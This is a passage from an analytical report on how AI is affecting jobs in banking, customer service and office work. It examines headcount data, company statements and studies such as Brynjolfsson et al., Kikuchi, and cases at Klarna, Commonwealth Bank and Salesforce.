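The fall in 2025 was the first since 2021. It was about 0.2%, small enough that one bank's restructuring could have caused it. Sixteen of the 25 banks still employed more people than in 2021.

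Banks' revenue per employee has been rising for years, which TABInsights interprets as extra capacity from AI and digital systems. But it is a loose measure of capacity, because it also rises when interest rates or share trading lift a bank's income, even if nobody works differently. At Goldman Sachs, it grew from $833,300 in 2011 to $1.35 million in 2021, before generative AI could have contributed.

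Revenue per employee can rise even when a business shrinks. HSBC cut its workforce by 28% between 2011 and 2025, from 288,316 to 208,720, while its revenue per employee rose by 33%. These figures imply that its total revenue fell by about 4%. JPMorgan and the Singaporean bank DBS each raised revenue per employee by about $122,000 between 2021 and 2025 while adding staff, although DBS's headcount fell by 4% in 2025, its first decline in that period.

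### The cuts at Barclays

Barclays announced in October 2026 that it was cutting about 5,000 jobs, or 5% of its workforce. It had cut 1,000 by then and planned to cut the other 4,000 by the end of the year, according to Business Standard's *Barclays to cut 5,000 jobs in AI-led cost drive* (2026).

Anna Cross, Barclays' finance director, linked the need for fewer software developers to AI. She also said about 60% concerned support functions, but it isn't entirely clear what the 60% refers to. The Reuters report in Business Standard applies it to the job cuts, which would mean about 3,000 support jobs. According to EconoTimes' *Barclays Expects Workforce Reduction of About 5,000 in Cost Drive* (2026), Cross was describing the bank's cost-cutting actions in general and did not give a share of the jobs.

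Barclays expects gross efficiency savings of more than £1.1 billion in 2027. Divided by 5,000 jobs, that is at least £220,000 each, far more than a typical support job costs, so much of the saving must come from elsewhere. Yet the bank forecasts that its total costs will fall by only £0.1 billion, from £18.5 billion in 2026 to £18.4 billion in 2027. The remaining savings will presumably offset pay rises and other cost increases or pay for investment, some of which may create jobs.

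Barclays chief executive C. S. Venkatakrishnan called AI "the icing on the cake, not the cake", and described a broader programme to standardise data, replace old systems and simplify processes. Carsten Maple, a professor at the University of Warwick, also thinks it would be wrong to attribute all 5,000 job cuts to AI, while the union Unite accused Barclays of using the technology as an excuse (Cameron, 2026, *AI is coming for bankers*).

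Barclays' earlier job cuts support the sceptics. The bank also cut 5,000 jobs in 2023, Fortune (2024) reported, and late that year it was considering up to 2,000 more, mainly in back-office roles, to save as much as £1 billion (Fortune, 2023). It was evidently able to make cuts of this size, in the same kind of job, before AI could do much of the work. The reduction in developers is better evidence of AI's effect because Cross named both the occupation and the reason, although she did not say how many developers would go.

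### Plans at other banks

Standard Chartered's chief executive, Bill Winters, was much blunter about replacing people. When the bank set out its plan in May 2026, he denied that it was about cutting costs and spoke of replacing "lower-value human capital" with investment in technology. *Banks lay groundwork for mass workforce cuts as AI takes hold* (Short, 2026) reports that he later apologised.

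Reports differ on the plan's size. TABInsights puts it at about 8,000 back-office and support jobs over five years, or 12% of the workforce, while Cameron puts it at 7,000 over four years. That is about 1,600 jobs a year by the first account and 1,750 by the second. The 12% cut would average about 2.4% of staff a year. If a tenth of employees leave each year anyway, the bank could reach that target by not replacing about a quarter of them.

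HSBC is reportedly considering cutting about 20,000 jobs over three to five years, or 4,000 to 6,700 a year. It lost an average of 5,700 jobs a year between 2011 and 2025, so the cuts would roughly match the pace of a decline that began long before generative AI. AI may now be one of the ways the bank reduces its workforce.

| Bank | Measured change | Planned or expected |
|---|---|---|
| Barclays | 1,000 jobs gone by October 2026 | About 4,000 more cuts by the end of 2026 |
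| Standard Chartered | No figure yet under the 2026 plan | 7,000 to 8,000 cuts over four or five years |
| HSBC | Nearly 80,000 fewer jobs between 2011 and 2025 | Reportedly about 20,000 cuts over three to five years |
| Citigroup | 4,900 fewer jobs in the third quarter of 2025 | Some jobs "no longer required", with no total given |
| JPMorgan | About 2,000 more jobs in the year to September 2025 | Probably fewer employees within five years, with no total given |

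Banks can reverse planned job cuts, as Commonwealth Bank of Australia did with a round it had linked to AI. TABInsights calculates that the world's largest banks could lose between 400,000 and 520,000 jobs by 2030 if they all made cuts like those at Standard Chartered and HSBC. But that projection is based on two banks that want to shrink, one of which has been shrinking for 14 years, while most of the largest banks have recently grown.

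Morgan Stanley warned in late 2025 that more than 200,000 European banking jobs could be at risk over five years. By June 2026 it had doubled its forecast of job losses from AI, according to *From mild to wild* (Norman, 2026). The headcount data so far can't show which forecast is more accurate.

### Faster operations staff at JPMorgan

In December 2025, Marianne Lake, who runs JPMorgan's consumer bank, said AI had doubled productivity gains from 3% to 6%. She expected operations specialists, who process work behind the scenes, to become 40% to 50% more productive.

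With the same amount of work, a team of 100 would then need only 67 to 71 people. To keep all 100 busy, the bank would need 40% to 50% more work. Under the elasticity formula, that requires a strong response from customers, which seems unlikely for operations work. Customers don't open a second current account or dispute more card payments just because the bank can process them cheaply. JPMorgan could still find the extra work by taking business from other banks, but those banks would then lose jobs.

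AI may affect jobs elsewhere in the bank differently. JPMorgan increased its wealth advisers from about 7,000 in 2020 to 10,000 in 2025, and DBS plans 18 new wealth centres in Asia by the end of 2027. Wealthy clients pay for personal advice, so a bank that saves money on processing has a reason to spend some of it on advisers. However, few operations specialists could move straight into those jobs. HSBC, by contrast, may cut the number of financial advisers in its UK wealth division by 70% as part of a wider push to use AI, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited by Cameron.

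### What 206 bankers reported and expected

Only 3% of bank executives said AI had led to workforce reductions at their firms, according to American Banker's *Bankers say AI is not eating jobs, yet* (2026). The survey, published in the spring, had 206 respondents, so about six reported reductions. Another 28% said AI had made their firms more efficient, and 12% said it had expanded what people in existing roles could do.

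Roughly ten times as many of the same executives expected job cuts as had seen AI cause any. At large national banks, 33% expected significant cuts in headcount within 12 months, as did 30% at midsize and regional banks.

The two answers may measure slightly different things, because a banker can expect cuts for reasons other than AI. The percentages are shares of executives rather than of jobs or banks, so if several respondents work at one large bank that has announced a restructuring, they can all correctly predict the same cuts. The forecast for midsize and regional banks is more surprising, since American banks with less than $250 billion in assets were still adding staff in late 2025. The forecasts cover the 12 months to spring 2027, so they can't yet be compared with the results.

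Executives in other industries also expect AI to affect jobs differently than it has so far, but banks have unusually good data for checking such expectations. Regulatory filings will show whether headcount at these groups of banks has fallen, though not whether AI was the reason.

### AI and banks' profits

If AI had already let banks do the same work with many fewer people, their profits should have risen. *The Innovation Tax* (Kikuchi, 2026) found that American banks that adopted AI performed better than others, but that adoption itself appeared to lower their profits.

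The study began with 809 bank holding companies and their filings from 2018 to 2025. It counted a bank as an adopter in any quarter when its report to regulators contained at least one keyword from a list. Some keywords, such as "ChatGPT" and "large language model", refer to generative AI, but the list also includes "digital transformation" and "robo-advisor". The study could therefore count a bank that only mentioned its digital transformation as an adopter and miss one that used chatbots without mentioning them.

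Kikuchi measured productivity by return on assets (profit as a percentage of a bank's assets) and return on equity (profit as a percentage of its shareholders' capital). In a model that allows banks to influence one another, adopters' return on equity was 0.42 percentage points higher. Kikuchi attributes this to selection, meaning that more profitable banks were more likely to adopt AI. That can't be the whole explanation, because the model removes permanent differences between banks. Banks may instead have adopted AI when their profits were improving.

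To separate the effect of adopting AI from differences between the banks that adopted it and those that didn't, the study then used synthetic difference-in-differences. This method weights the banks without AI so that their combined profits before 2023 follow those of the adopters as closely as possible. After adoption, return on equity fell by 4.3 percentage points relative to the comparison group, a very large drop given that the average bank earned 10.8%. The estimated fall was 5.2 points at smaller banks and 1.3 at larger ones.

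The sample is far too small to support such a precise account. Only 126 of the 809 institutions had complete data, and the comparison used ten adopters and 36 other banks. A 43-point fall in one adopter's return could produce the entire average effect. The study also dates the start of adoption to early 2023, when rising interest rates and the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank hurt some banks much more than others.

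The quarterly results don't fit the headline finding either. In the quarter before adopters first mentioned AI, their return on equity was already 3.1 points below the comparison group's, although the weighting should have brought that gap close to zero. When they first mentioned it, their return improved by 1.9 points. Kikuchi suggests that the banks had spent heavily on preparation and then began to recover. That is possible, but it would mean that adoption began before the first mention and that the before-and-after comparison uses the wrong date.

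The paper also reports 24,270 observations for its regressions on profits, though it has profit figures for only 13,777. It gives the same total for large banks, small banks and all banks together. These inconsistencies and the ten-bank sample leave the effect of AI on bank profits unknown.

Even a sound estimate would be weak evidence about employment. Kikuchi attributes the lower profits partly to the cost of data scientists and consultants, so a bank's profits could fall because it was hiring. Profits could also fall at a bank that was cutting clerical jobs but had to pay for new computer systems first.

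### From bank headcount to net job loss

The American filings cover growing banks as well as shrinking ones, so they measure net job loss in one industry better than most data on AI and employment. But some of the work may have moved to software suppliers or financial technology companies, which the filings don't cover. The financial technology companies are too small to have absorbed most of it. According to Kiernan, corporate banking employs seven times as many people as financial technology, and branch banking eight times as many. If those two kinds of banking make up most of the 2.1 million bank jobs, financial technology companies would have had to grow by more than half to take on 81,000 people.

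Attributing the loss to AI is much harder. Nearly every large bank uses AI, so there are no similar banks without it to compare them with. Small banks use less of it and have kept their staff, but they also had no restructuring on the scale of Citigroup's. Researchers could compare departments within a bank, such as a call centre that got an AI tool early and one that got it late, but the public filings give only totals.

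Headcount figures also leave out the jobs that banks would have created without AI. Estrada reports that Bank of America wants its workforce to stay flat, and that consultants told Fortune banks are using AI to put off new hiring for as long as they can. PNC was already keeping its workforce flat before generative AI. Its chief executive, Bill Demchak, says it employs as many people as it did ten years ago, when it was a third of the size, because of automation and changes to its branches. He expects AI to speed this up.

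Applicants may be the most affected. Short reports that Debasish Patnaik, a senior partner at McKinsey, says banks are cutting their intake of junior analysts by as much as two-thirds. If a bank recruits 100 graduates instead of 300 and 200 more of its experienced staff stay on, its headcount won't change.

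## How the work itself changes in customer service and other office jobs

A firm can hand much of its work to AI and still employ the same number of people. Suppose a support team of ten works 400 hours a week, and a chatbot takes over most of the routine questions:

| Team's hours per week | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Routine questions | 300 | 120 |
| Complicated cases | 100 | 180 |
| Checking the chatbot's answers and correcting its mistakes | 0 | 60 |
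| Updating the help pages it relies on | 0 | 40 |

The team still has ten people, but the routine questions that beginners usually start on now fill three full-time jobs instead of seven or eight. The firm may therefore want to replace the next person who leaves with someone experienced.

### An AI assistant for support agents

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on this kind of work. It covers 5,172 agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. An assistant built on GPT-3, a language model older than ChatGPT, suggested replies and links to technical documents, which the agents were free to ignore. The company introduced the assistant mainly in late 2020 and early 2021, so the results are for a much weaker tool than those now on sale.

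Agents needed a three-hour training session before they could use the assistant, and only two people gave the sessions, so members of the same team started at different times. In the average team, the share of agents with access rose from 5% in October 2020 to 70% in January 2021. The researchers used difference-in-differences to compare agents who had the assistant with those who did not yet have it or never got it.

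Selection mattered here too, because the agents who got the assistant were already resolving 2.0 problems an hour, compared with 1.7 for those who never got it. The assistant appeared to raise output by 24% before the researchers adjusted for differences between agents, and by 15% after they did.

The gain was 36% for the least skilled fifth of agents and close to zero for the most skilled. Agents who used the assistant did as well with two months' experience as agents without it did with more than six. The developers had given extra weight to top performers' chats when training the assistant, so it probably passed those agents' methods on to everyone else. The best agents had little to learn from it, and the quality of their work fell slightly.

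*Generative AI in Action* (2026) found a similar pattern in a field experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. With AI, weaker agents got better ratings from customers, while the top fifth of agents got worse ratings and more of their customers came back with the same problem.

Among agents at the software company with less than six months' experience, the assistant was also associated with a fall of about 10 percentage points in the rate of quitting, from 25%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues are more cautious about this result, because managers may have given the assistant to people they expected to stay.

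### Why helping beginners can reduce demand for them

The researchers estimate that the company could have handled the same number of problems with 12% fewer working hours. Whether it would need fewer agents depends on how many more questions customers ask. People rarely contact technical support just because it has become faster, although long waits may now deter some people.

If the number of questions stays the same, hiring can fall much more than headcount. Industry estimates suggest that 60% of contact-centre agents leave each year. Suppose a centre has 100 agents, AI reduces the number it needs to 88, and annual turnover falls from 60% to 50% because the job has become more pleasant:

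| | Before AI | First year with AI | Later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents at the start of the year | 100 | 100 | 88 |
| Agents who leave | 60 | 50 | 44 |
| New agents hired | 60 | 38 | 44 |

Headcount falls by 12%, but hiring falls by 37% in the first year and stays 27% lower after that. Companies hire fewer people because the beginners they do hire perform better and stay longer.

Companies could also have reason to hire more beginners. If someone with two months' experience can do the work of someone with six, a company has less reason to pay for experience. The study can't show which effect is stronger because it has no data on wages or hiring. The assistant also only advised human agents, but a company can use the same chat records to train a system that answers customers directly, and may then not need beginners at all.

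### Klarna

The Swedish payments company Klarna launched an AI customer service chatbot in early 2024. According to Fortune (2024), Klarna said the chatbot did the work of 700 full-time agents, shortened the average conversation from 11 minutes to two and reduced repeat enquiries by 25%.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that paying too much attention to cost had led to "lower quality", and that customers should always be able to reach a person. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that the company was testing a group of remote workers who log in when they want to, as Uber drivers do. Klarna hoped they would eventually replace the few thousand agents it employed through contractors.

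Many people took this as an admission that the chatbot had failed. Siemiatkowski disagreed, telling an interviewer quoted by OODA Loop that it still handled 1.3 million requests a month, which had previously taken about 800 people. That is plausible if each person handled two conversations at once, as chat agents often do. Otherwise, at 11 minutes per request, each would have had to work about 300 hours a month, nearly twice a full-time job. Klarna seems to have added people for harder cases while keeping the chatbot for easy ones. Customer Experience Dive reports that Siemiatkowski wants human help to be a "VIP experience" and still plans to reduce headcount and outsourcing in the long run.

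Klarna's own workforce has also shrunk a great deal, but largely for other reasons. Contractors employed most of the support agents, so replacing 700 or 800 of them would hardly affect Klarna's headcount. The decline also began before generative AI could have caused it. Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030* says Klarna had around 7,000 employees in 2022, while *Here's How Klarna Has Cut Staff in Half While Raising Pay* (Shibu, 2025) puts the number at 5,527. The lower figure is probably from the end of that year, because it matches the 49% fall that Klarna reports from then to the end of 2025. If so, about 1,500 jobs had gone within a month or so of ChatGPT's release. Klarna also had a strong reason to save money, because investors had cut their valuation of the company by about 85% (Heise, *After AI offensive*).

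From 2023 Klarna stopped most hiring outside engineering and let its workforce shrink as people left. Klarna's *Annual Report 2025* shows who remained, not counting consultants:

| Klarna employees | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,422 | 2,795 | −18% |
| Managers below the top team | 1,032 | 732 | −29% |
| Non-managers | 2,378 | 2,053 | −14% |
| Aged 30 or under | 775 | 474 | −39% |
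| Aged 31 to 50 | 2,594 | 2,268 | −13% |

During 2025, 740 people left. Headcount fell by 627, so Klarna hired only about 113 people, or roughly one for every seven who left. (The report's turnover table starts from a slightly lower headcount, which would imply about 168 hires.)

Part of the drop among younger staff is due to ageing. If the 775 were spread evenly between the ages of 23 and 30, about 97 would have turned 31 during the year. The rest of the drop, about 200, is young people who left and whom Klarna did not replace with others their age. The report doesn't give the reasons, and a hiring freeze would have this effect with or without AI.

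Siemiatkowski had expected Klarna to end 2025 with 2,500 employees, but it had about 300 more. The company now plans to cut a third of its roles by 2030. If a fifth of staff leave each year, it could make that cut over four years without layoffs by replacing about half of those who leave. Revenue was still growing in the third quarter of 2026, when it rose 12%, according to Retail-News' *Payment* (2026).

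### Commonwealth Bank and Salesforce

Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its decision much faster. In July 2025 it announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI system that answers phone calls. The bank said the system had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union said calls were actually rising, and the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phone. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank apologised, said it had been wrong to consider the jobs redundant, and let the 45 people choose whether to stay, move to another job in the bank or leave.

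Even the bank's own figure of 2,000 calls would not have justified the cuts. In a 38-hour week, 45 people work 1,710 hours, so each call would have to take about 51 minutes to fill their time. If each call took ten minutes, the system would have done the work of about nine people. The bank misjudged how much work was left, but the case doesn't show that the system was useless.

Salesforce, an American business software company, reported a much larger cut. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said on a podcast in about September 2025 that AI agents had allowed it to reduce its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. The company said it had moved hundreds of support workers to other departments, such as sales and professional services, and no longer needed to replace support engineers who left. These transfers could account for only a small part of the reduction of about 4,000, and Salesforce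 did not say how many of the other workers resigned and how many it dismissed.

Only weeks earlier, Benioff had said AI would not lead to mass layoffs of white-collar workers. ITPro's *‘Humans must remain at the center of the story’* reports that Salesforce had by then paused hiring of engineers and support staff while recruiting more salespeople, and that it had filled 51% of its vacancies internally in the first quarter of 2025. Both of Benioff's statements could be true if most of the support staff resigned or changed jobs. But Salesforce sells AI agents for customer service, so it benefits commercially from presenting its own support department as a success. The figures of 9,000 and 5,000 are Benioff's, and Salesforce's total headcount would be a better measure of net job loss.

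### Changes within jobs and between them

Job adverts can show such changes across the whole economy. Wang and colleagues drew 9.4 million adverts from more than 188 million published between January 2021 and June 2025. They used a language model to list the tasks in each advert and mark a task as exposed if generative AI could do it much faster without loss of quality.

Average exposure can fall because employers advertise fewer of the exposed jobs, or because they ask for different tasks in the same jobs. Suppose half of all adverts are for support agents, with 60% of their tasks exposed to AI, and half are for repair technicians, with 20%. Average exposure is 40%. Later, support agents make up only 40% of adverts, and only 50% of their tasks are exposed. The average is now 32%, and the fall of 8 percentage points has three parts:

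- The changed mix of jobs, with tasks as they were, lowers the average by 4 points.
- The changed tasks, with the mix as it was, lower it by 5 points.
- The two changes together add back 1 point, because the less exposed support job now counts for less.

In the actual adverts, the mix of jobs accounted for 52% of the fall in exposure, changed tasks for 39%, and the combination of the two for the remaining 9%. This doesn't mean that employers redesigned 39% of jobs.

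Senior jobs changed earlier, and the mix accounted for 71% of the change in their exposure. In junior jobs, all three parts contributed substantially. Beginners may therefore find fewer openings in exposed occupations and different duties in the openings that remain.

A study that gives every occupation a fixed score for its exposure to AI would miss changes in tasks. Job adverts can show some of these changes, but they describe what employers want from new recruits, so they can't show how much existing employees' work has changed. Someone already in the job may have stopped doing a task years before the firm next advertises the post.

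### What firms do with existing staff

Firms that use AI are much more likely to retrain people than to lay them off, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's annual survey of businesses in New York and northern New Jersey. *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026), on the bank's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, reports the August 2026 results. Among service firms using AI, just over a third had retrained staff because of it and 4% had laid people off in the previous six months. About 15% had hired fewer people than they otherwise would have, and 13% had hired more.

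Those percentages look much like the previous year's, when 12% had hired fewer people and 1% had laid people off. But 61% of service firms now use AI, up from 40%. The share of all service firms that hired fewer people because of AI therefore rose from about 5% to 9%, and the share that laid people off because of it rose from 0.4% to 2.4%. None of these figures measures how many jobs were involved.

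Campus Technology (2025) reported that 13% of service firms in the 2025 survey predicted layoffs due to AI within six months. The 4% figure from the 2026 survey is well below that, but it covers only the six months to August 2026, not the period of the forecast.

Retraining is also not necessarily an alternative to dismissal. Most firms were teaching people to use AI in their current jobs, such as by writing instructions for a chatbot, automating repetitive tasks or checking AI's answers for mistakes. Few were preparing them for a different role, perhaps because only 17% of workers at the typical service firm that has adopted AI use it. A firm that gives 50 accountants a workshop on chatbots counts as retraining its staff, even if none of their jobs was at risk. The survey therefore can't show what usually happens to people whose main tasks AI has taken over.

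### Whether firms will run short of experienced staff

People usually become experts by first doing simple work under supervision. If AI does the simple work, firms may save money now but lack experienced staff later. This concern has some basis, since firms that adopted Copilot hired fewer junior programmers but about as many experienced ones, and junior employment has fallen more generally at American firms that adopted AI.

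Suppose a firm needs 100 senior engineers and loses ten a year. It hires 20 juniors a year, and half of them stay for the five years it takes to become senior, which replaces the losses. If it cuts hiring to 12 juniors a year, the number of seniors stays the same for five years. After that it gains six seniors a year instead of ten and has to recruit the other four from competitors. If its competitors have also cut their junior hiring, there won't be enough seniors for all of them. Each firm has a reason to let others do the training, because a junior it has trained can leave for a rival.

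Yu and Moon (2026) interviewed six senior software engineers and eight students or recent graduates in South Korea for *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* They found that seniors now use AI for small jobs, such as minor bug fixes, that they would once have given to a beginner. The students also relied on AI in their courses, so they had less practice working through problems on their own. The two groups saw the situation differently, which made it harder for either to correct.

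The interviews show how training could break down, but not how often it does. The participants came from the researchers' own contacts, and none of the younger ones had started work in the industry. Yu and Moon also acknowledge that entry-level jobs exposed to AI began to weaken in early 2022, before ChatGPT, so AI can't be the only reason juniors are missing out on experience.

The customer-support study offers some evidence against the concern. When the assistant broke down for a few minutes or hours, agents who had been using it for several months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it, apparently because they had learned from its suggestions. The improvement was clear among agents who had followed the suggestions closely and absent among those who often ignored them. But outages were rare, so the estimates are imprecise, and the researchers could measure only how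 quickly agents worked during them, not whether they solved the problem.

Learning good replies to fairly stable technical questions is also different from learning to design software or judge a loan. A support agent who uses the assistant still talks to the customer and sees whether the advice works, while a junior whose tasks have gone to a senior colleague with an AI tool gets no practice. AI is therefore more likely to help beginners learn if firms keep them in the job. *When AI does entry-level work, how do rookies learn the ropes?* (Crosman, 2026) cites Carissa Robb, a consultant and former TD Bank executive, who argues that companies need new ways to combine apprenticeships with AI.

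It is too early for a shortage of experienced workers to have appeared. Junior hiring at American companies that adopted AI began to fall in 2023, so in an occupation where people take five years to become senior, the number of new senior workers would start to fall in about 2028. That would cause a shortage only if companies still needed as many experienced people. AI that can do a senior engineer's work would prevent the shortage, but it would also threaten the jobs that today's juniors are training for.
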